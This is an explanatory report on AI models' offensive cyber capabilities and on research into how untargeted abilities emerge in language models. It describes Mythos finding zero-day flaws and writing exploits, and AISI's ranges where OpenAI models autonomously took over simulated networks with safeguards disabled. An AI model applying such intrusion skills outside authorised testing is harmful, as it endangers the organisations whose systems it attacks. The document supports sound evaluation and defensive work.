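A model tested on old flaws may have read about them and their exploits during training. Carlini and colleagues therefore also asked Mythos to look for new flaws in widely used software. They gave it an offline copy of a program and a short request to find a vulnerability. Its finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. No one had reported these flaws, so Mythos can't have learned about them from its training data.

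Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. Professional reviewers went through 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But when Anthropic published, the maintainers of the affected programs had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the company withheld the details of the rest, and outsiders cannot yet verify most of the total. Anthropic did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents, which will let it prove later that it had them.

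Mythos also failed at times. It found a serious flaw in a program that keeps virtual computers separate from the machine they run on, but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

### Was the skill untargeted?

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They say the same improvements that make a model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. AISI seems to agree about the general pattern. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in the institute's view, such skills increasingly arise as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy.

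Anthropic's statement is narrower than some readers took it to be. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, went further than Anthropic did when it said the company had not trained the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's wording does not rule out a great deal of security material in pretraining, or coding tasks in which spotting a flaw was part of the job. Carlini and colleagues themselves credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", which can only have come from training.

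If Anthropic's training mix is as heavy on code as Olmo 3's, Mythos had extensive practice reading programs, running them and working out why they fail. Writing an exploit uses the same skills.

An outsider also can't argue from motive, as one could with the identification of anonymous writers. Security skill is worth a lot of money, especially to defenders, and a company that has built a powerful hacking tool has an obvious reason to say that it didn't set out to. So the claim that training didn't target exploit writing rests on Anthropic's word. If the company is right, the training still targeted closely related skills.

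### Step change or trend?

Anthropic's own documents support both readings. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores generally, and Cheng and colleagues call its ability to write exploits a step change. Yet Carlini and colleagues conclude in the April report that progress of this kind "should be no surprise". They argue that writing exploits is mostly a matter of combining well-understood parts, and that only months earlier, models had gone from finding almost nothing to writing simple exploits.

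Evidence of a trend dates from well before Mythos. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release, reported that models succeeded at around 50% of apprentice-level security tasks, up from under 9% in 2023. It also reported that 2025 was the first year a model completed an expert-level task. By April 2026, Mythos was succeeding at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank analysis, describes sophisticated security skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, says that capabilities "remain on trend".

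AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, it estimated 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

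AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether those two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The test could not settle this because it was too easy to measure the limit of Mythos's ability. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

The most careful outside assessment is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos reached in April the score that the line projected for November, a lead of about 7 months (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the line.

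Most of those benchmarks measure exploit writing, and Epoch thinks the size of the advance in finding flaws is unclear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may partly reflect higher spending rather than a more capable model. Anthropic was giving defenders up to $100 million worth of use at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

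Some evidence suggests that they would have. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 had already found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code before they got access to Mythos. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

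Results on one of Anthropic's own tests also look more like fast, steady growth. The test measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, using 12 attacks that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos succeeded at all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The total for Anthropic's recent models had been doubling roughly every three weeks, and at that rate a 75% increase would take a little under three weeks.

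Anyone who followed the scores through 2025 should have expected models to be able to write exploits before long, but could not have predicted the size of the improvement in April. Exploit writing, unlike flaw finding, improved fairly abruptly, since Opus 4.6 scored close to zero on several tests and Mythos scored far higher.

### Was it found in time?

Anthropic discovered that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws before it released the model. It already ran security tests on each new model, and when Mythos reached the top of the scale on most of them, a small team spent several weeks testing it on real software. Some engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

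The company then limited access to Mythos. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology and security firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. It also donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model and also planned to offer it only to a small set of companies. Anthropic said it would develop safeguards against the most dangerous uses and try them first on a less capable model.

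This is a better outcome than in most of the earlier cases, where people noticed an ability only after release. Still, the first independent figures were too low, because AISI tested an early version of Mythos before the announcement. That version took over "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the institute's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. A newer version that AISI tested later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the first network and 3 of 10 on the second. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing's members received the newer version. The mix-up also fed the dispute about hype, because people who said Mythos was about as good as GPT-5.5 were right about the early version, whose scores they had seen.

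AISI's networks were easy targets, too, because they had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded in April that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, and it began building a harder test.

### December 2026: a network with no planted way in

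The harder test, "Zero Energy", took five months to build and simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI with it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI had planted a chain of weaknesses in the earlier networks for the model to discover, but it planted none in Zero Energy. It gave the models a goal but no hints.

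On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

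The result surprised AISI, which built the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it to last "a lot longer". CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, citing the institute's statement, reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and progress still exceeded them. AISI also saw behaviour that had not appeared on its earlier test networks: the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

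Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards against misuse switched off, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could get them to do.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
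- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

The last condition was an error in the network's set-up that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "assumed compromise". The result is good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network, the error does not explain the gap between the models. AISI thinks that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human partner could each have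 raised the scores.

An outside firm's test of the earlier Astra model had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy did not test this skill, because it had nobody to evade. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result gives no evidence that a model could get past a capable security team, and no proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, since many of those are less secure than the simulation.

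When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model's security risk "Critical", the company's highest rating, which none of its models had reached before. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI released the model broadly and relied on stronger safeguards to block harmful use. Either approach works only while the developer controls the model. AISI's comparisons suggest that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are 4 to 6 months behind the best models in security skill, and Haigh expects them to match the Astra models during 2027.

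## Where do untargeted abilities come from?

Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview to general progress in code, reasoning and autonomy. That leaves open where these general skills come from, because pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token, and it isn't obvious why this should produce them. Researchers can partly answer this, mostly for small models and simple abilities, where they can look inside the network and repeat the training.

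### Predicting text takes the skills that produced it

A training document might contain this worked sum:

*Four pens at £3 cost £12. Two notebooks at £5 cost £10. Together they cost £22.*

A model can predict most of these tokens from the usual wording of such problems, but not the last number. Suppose that number is a single token. A model that has learned only to expect a two-digit number might give each of the 90 candidates a probability of 1/90, for a loss of 4.50. A model that can add might give "22" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. Training favours any change to the parameters that makes the right total more likely. Over millions of different sums, a procedure for adding does this better than a list of stored answers.

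The same reasoning applies to reading. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group, but people know at once that it means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 on a question people answer with certainty, and it will often mispredict the text that follows.

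Such tokens barely move the average loss. Arora and Goyal start from a published scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many models, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.61 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove because a writer usually has several good ways to continue. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.10. Ten times as many of each gives 1.86, only 12% lower. But the avoidable part of the loss, which includes the failed sums and misread pronouns, falls by half, from 0.49 to 0.25, so a small drop in total loss can come with a large gain in skill.

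#### Compressing pictures and sound

Researchers can test how general these skills are by using data that looks nothing like the training text. Any model that predicts the next token can also compress files through arithmetic coding. This method stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so better predictions produce smaller files. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A receiver with the same model can recover the tokens exactly.

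Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on web text, books and code. They cut greyscale photographs into patches of 2,048 pixels, at one byte per pixel, and recorded speech into 2,048-byte segments, with a gigabyte of each. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

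| Data | Chinchilla | A standard compressor | Small models trained only on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 8.3% | 23.0% (LZMA2) | 17–31% |
| Photographs | 48.0% | 58.5% (PNG) | 185–216% |
| Speech | 21.0% | 30.3% (FLAC) | 131–228% |
| Random bytes | 100.8% | 100.0% (LZMA2) | 196–224% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla beat formats designed for pictures and sound. The small models trained on Wikipedia made the same files bigger, so training on text does not always produce this ability. These models had at most 3.2 million parameters and were trained on far less varied text than Chinchilla, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and training text.

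Using Chinchilla this way is impractical because the receiver also needs the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the saving is less than one gigabyte.

The result for sound has also held up poorly. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) tested Meta's text-trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on 12 collections of music, speech, birdsong and sound effects. FLAC compressed 11 of them better. Llama 2 reduced CD-quality commercial music to 79% of its original size, compared with 57% for FLAC. FLAC also did better on most of the low-fidelity audio, the kind Delétang and colleagues had used.

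Llama 2 shrank all 12 collections, so it found some structure in each. But a much smaller model that Long and colleagues trained on audio reduced a set of Beethoven piano recordings to 13% of their original size, while Llama 2 reduced them only to 75%. Training on text seems to give a model a real but weak ability to find patterns in unfamiliar sequences, and training on the relevant kind of data improves that ability a lot.

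### Learning from the prompt

Chinchilla compressed the photographs without any change to its parameters, so it had to pick up the regularities of each patch from the bytes it had already read. Its predictions generally improved as it read further. This is in-context learning, which also let GPT-4 write in a laboratory's own programming language after reading the documentation.

Researchers understand one mechanism behind it well. Almost all chat models are transformers, networks whose layers contain many *attention heads*. For each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the tokens with the largest weights. These weights are the head's *attention pattern*.

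Some attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name "The Dursleys" appears several times. Their models read the name as four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When a model has read the full name once and reaches "The D urs" again, these heads help it predict "leys".

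1. In an early layer, one head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The first "leys" now carries the label "comes after *urs*".
2. In a later layer, a second head works at the current token, the second "urs". It gives most weight to the position whose label matches that token, which is the first "leys".
3. The second head copies "leys" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

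The second head is called an induction head. The mechanism needs two layers because the first "leys" and the second "urs" share no information until the first step is done, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The procedure works for any tokens, including random strings the model has never seen, but it can also cause errors. Once Olsson's models had formed induction heads, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the passage, because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley".

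Training builds this machinery because text is repetitive. In one training set of 41.7 billion tokens, almost a third completed a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the same stretch of text.

#### How much do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer. Induction heads formed during the same period.

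Two experiments suggested that induction heads caused the change. Single-layer models don't normally show it, but they did when the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer could do the matching. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

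The proposal turned out to be too broad. In-context learning usually refers to a different ability, doing a task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this directly in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found that it depends mainly on other heads, called function vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Removing these heads badly damaged performance. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the function vector heads stayed in place.

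Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, and they never saw the opposite change. They suggested that learning to copy might help models learn the more abstract mechanism.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn other tasks from context. They trained a billion-parameter model from scratch but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. The model became far worse at repeating random sequences. They gave it 34 tasks whose answers required more than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". It averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for a normally trained model. When the solved examples did not contain the right answer, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model. It learned these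 tasks at about the same time in training as the normal model, but without the usual abrupt change in the loss.

The scores are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, though a larger pair of models showed similar trends. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model must become good at copying before it can learn in context. In-context learning seems to be several abilities, and next-token prediction rewards each of them separately.

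### What changes inside a model when an ability arrives

Induction heads suggest a more general account, in which a model gains an ability when its attention heads learn to attend to the right parts of the text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points in training. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

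The tasks were simple. In one, the model had to copy a string it had just seen. In another, it had to continue a numbered list. In a third, it was given a story about John and Mary in which John gives something away, and it had to name Mary as the recipient. For each run, the researchers found the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct.

The probability of the right answer typically stayed near zero and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. Some of the smallest never learned the copying task, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. The timing of an ability's appearance depended partly on the random seed, which matters for the dispute over sudden jumps.

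To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the checkpoint where an ability first appeared with the one before it, at most 1,000 training steps earlier. They ran the same prompt through both, then replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with the same head's pattern from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 that raised the probability of the right answer most. Replacing all 16 patterns at once recovered most of the later model's performance. So the earlier model already had most of the components it needed for the task, but its heads were attending to the wrong parts of the text. In the story, one head put much of its attention weight on "John" before the ability appeared and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

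This is good causal evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested. Copying also consists mostly of attending to the right place, so it is less surprising that transferring the attention pattern transfers the ability. The choice of heads did generalize somewhat across prompts. In the 410-million-parameter model, the sets chosen for two different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

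#### Why the change is abrupt

Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the model reads 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each new bit encodes whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the new bit, so an attention head gains nothing from finding part of the pattern. The loss on each output bit stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly as heads learned to attend to the right inputs.

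When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned the task almost immediately. A second task had the opposite difficulty, a simple pattern in a long sequence. With 512 cells in each step of the sequence, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but with the same push they learned at once. More attention heads also helped on both tasks. The researchers suspect that each head searches for the pattern independently, so extra heads improve the odds that one will find it. This could partly explain why larger models acquire abilities sooner.

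The small Olmo 3 has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study, and nobody knows whether the account extends to an ability like writing exploits. Such an ability involves many steps, each of which may depend on different attention heads. It also requires stored facts, which an attention pattern does not supply.

#### Does the ability come from the data or from the network?

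People who study complex systems disagree about which of these explains untargeted abilities. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that abilities arise from the interaction of very many simple nonlinear units, and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. He cites experiments in which changing one starting weight by 0.0000000001 altered the trained network as much as randomly choosing all the starting weights again.

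Krakauer and colleagues attribute these abilities mainly to the training data. They contrast systems such as fluids, where simple identical parts produce complex behaviour, with systems such as brains and economies, which extract their structure from a complex environment. They place language models firmly in the second group.

The Pythia runs partly fit both views. Small differences at the start affect when a small model gains an ability, and whether it gains it at all. But runs with different seeds use the same text and tend to end up with the same abilities. In the largest model, 16 of its 384 heads were enough to make an ability appear earlier, so the change is easier to trace than Havlík's argument suggests. He relies mainly on analogies with physics and biology, and offers no experiment of his own on how a particular ability forms.

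### Combining skills that the model learned separately

Rogers and Luccioni objected that supposedly new abilities may have been in the training data. Arora and Goyal argue that this can't be true of most combinations of skills.

Suppose language involves 10,000 basic skills, such as resolving a pronoun, using a metaphor or adding two numbers. There are about 416 trillion ways to choose four of them. Olmo 3's pretraining text has 5.9 trillion tokens. Even if every token added a new combination, the text would contain under 2% of them. A model that can handle a tenth of the combinations must therefore handle many that were not in its pretraining text.

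Explaining why a model should become able to do so is harder. Arora and Goyal picture language as a huge collection of short texts, each drawing on a few random skills. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about the texts that need that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills as its success rate on questions about the texts that need all of them. As a model grows, the avoidable part of its loss falls, and it gets fewer of these questions wrong.

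Because the skills are mixed at random, the remaining mistakes can't all fall on a few combinations. If a model misreads 10% of all texts, it will misread roughly 10% of the texts that need a typical skill, and not much more than 10% of those that need a typical pair of skills. If its overall error rate halves, both figures roughly halve. Arora and Goyal prove a precise version of this, in which competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

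The proof takes the scaling law as given and does not explain how the network combines skills. It also assumes that skills are mixed at random, which is not true of real text. Many documents combine grammar with irony, but hardly any combine Welsh verse with tax law, and little follows from the theory about combinations that writers avoid. The proof further assumes that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a text, and that mistakes on them rise and fall with the avoidable loss.

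#### Tests of the idea

If skills build on each other, a model should usually learn the parts before the whole. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or translating it, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One composite task is to translate a Spanish word into English and then reverse its letters, so "hola" becomes "hello" and then "olleh".

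The models learned the tasks in a similar order, even when their training data differed a lot. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. In 54 of 76 cases, a model learned a composite task no earlier than the tasks it was made from. In 19 cases it learned the composite task before one of its parts, and in three it learned it before both. Those exceptions are hard to reconcile with a strict building-block theory. A model may sometimes learn a common combination as a single skill, or the test of the simple task may have been harder than it looked.

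A model may also need more than the component skills to do a composite task. Liu and colleagues tried to predict how each composite task would develop from the way the model represents other tasks internally. The predictions were good when based on other composite tasks and clearly worse when based only on simple ones. Composite tasks seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps a skill of chaining steps together.

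A more direct test is to teach a model two skills separately and then ask for both at once. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which a model must write a short text showing several named skills. The model was poor at *modus ponens* (if A then B; A; therefore B) and the statistical syllogism (most As are B; this is an A; so it is probably B). The researchers trained a new token for each, using 300 examples that never included the other. Given both tokens, the model wrote texts that used both arguments with high accuracy. This supports Arora and Goyal, though many of the examples mixed the new skill with one or two others, so the model had practised combining skills.

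*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a similar set-up, in which each skill is a set of trained numbers fed into the model along with the text. Skills that worked well alone could interfere with each other when combined. Training a combination until it worked sometimes damaged one of the original skills. Two versions of a skill could work equally well alone, yet only one of them would work with a given second skill. The researchers examined the model's internals but did not find the cause.

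Both experiments add skills to a finished model. During pretraining, a model learns its skills together, from text that already mixes them, so the interference may be milder. But the results show that a model can be good at every part of a task without being good at the whole task, which makes it hard to infer what else a model can do from a list of its skills.

### Does later training teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

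Pretraining could in principle supply all of these abilities, and dialogue tuning could only bring them out. *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), makes the best-known case for this. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

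InstructGPT can follow instructions in French even though its tuning was almost entirely in English, which fits this view. Krakauer and colleagues cite an argument that also fits it, that many supposedly emergent abilities are a predictable improvement in in-context learning, aided by tuning that makes models better at following instructions.

*LIMA* tested mostly everyday requests, though, where clarity and organisation matter a lot. A thousand examples can set a model's style, but that doesn't tell us what a model could learn from 2.27 million, the number used for Olmo 3.

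It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches new abilities or reveals existing ones. It raised R1-Zero's mathematics score about fivefold, which no change of format could explain. But if all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the method can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that the original models could solve more problems than the trained ones if they were allowed enough attempts. This comparison is one of several ways to distinguish teaching from revealing.

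A model can still build up new skills in stages. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The reinforcement learning taught the model to combine operations it already knew, and it could then solve combinations it had not seen, including longer ones. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect.

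The difference between teaching a model an ability and bringing out one it already has is partly a matter of degree. If a model finds a correct ten-step proof once in a million attempts, and training makes it find one every time, the proof was always among its possible outputs, but the ability is new to the model's users.

Training in one subject can also affect a model's abilities in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning tended to improve it in other fields, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks. If Anthropic's account of Mythos is right, the model's exploit writing is a far larger case of the same kind of transfer. Testing that would require versions of Mythos from before and after each stage of its training, which only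 Anthropic has.

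## Do abilities really appear suddenly as models grow?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly from one model size to the next. Whether they find a jump depends largely on how they score a model's answers and how many times they train a model of each size. A small model can pick up a simple ability within 1,000 steps of training, but that doesn't show that abilities also jump between sizes, because each size is a separate training run.

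### The case for sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered results from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph of score against model size, the line for such an ability stays close to random guessing up to some threshold size and then rises well above chance, so extending the flat part would not predict the rise.

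Two of their tasks show the pattern:

- **Arithmetic.** The models added and subtracted three-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it had 68 billion.
- **MMLU.** This is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than that. Models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

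In a third case, a larger model succeeded at a task where researchers had suspected a design problem. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign.

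The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason.

Even where a jump occurs is partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues say three-digit addition emerged in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, which got only 8% of the sums right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, instead places the jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The GPT-3 family had no model between those two sizes, so the results don't show how steeply accuracy rose between them.

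### How scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues noted that their own evidence might be misleading, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer may hide gradual progress on the parts. They checked the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a full explanation on this idea. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

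accuracy = pᵏ

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p, the accuracy on each token, from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Steady progress on each token therefore looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, and longer answers make the climb steeper. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they are not, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

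Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.2 gets one in 3,125 five-token answers completely right. On a 500-question test, it would score zero about 85% of the time and seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers counted only perfect answers, the ability to produce the longer answers seemed to appear abruptly. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got some answers completely right.

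They also found that two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities on a list that Wei had compiled by hand. One is exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right. The other is multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. The significance of the 92% figure depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two methods.

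Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created an apparent jump on purpose. Small image networks got steadily better at reading handwritten digits as they grew. When the researchers gave credit only if a network read every digit in a group correctly, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. It argues only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and it accepts that language models may have real ones. Schaeffer was blunter, telling Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

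### Objections to partial credit

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a near miss is of little use. The same holds for a cyberattack that needs every step to work. If each of 32 steps succeeded independently with probability 0.9, the whole attack would work 3% of the time. At 0.97 it would work 38% of the time, so a small improvement on each step would make the attack much more likely to succeed.

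This reply is correct, but it changes the claim, because it shows that a model's usefulness or danger can rise steeply without showing that anything inside the model changed steeply. Wei accepts that a smoother measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the all-or-nothing score, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which measures would show a jump, or when.

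Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If a model answers 2724, edit distance counts only one wrong token, but the answer is off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also dispute the claim that the jumps disappear with more test data, because Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the new results on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like another even step.

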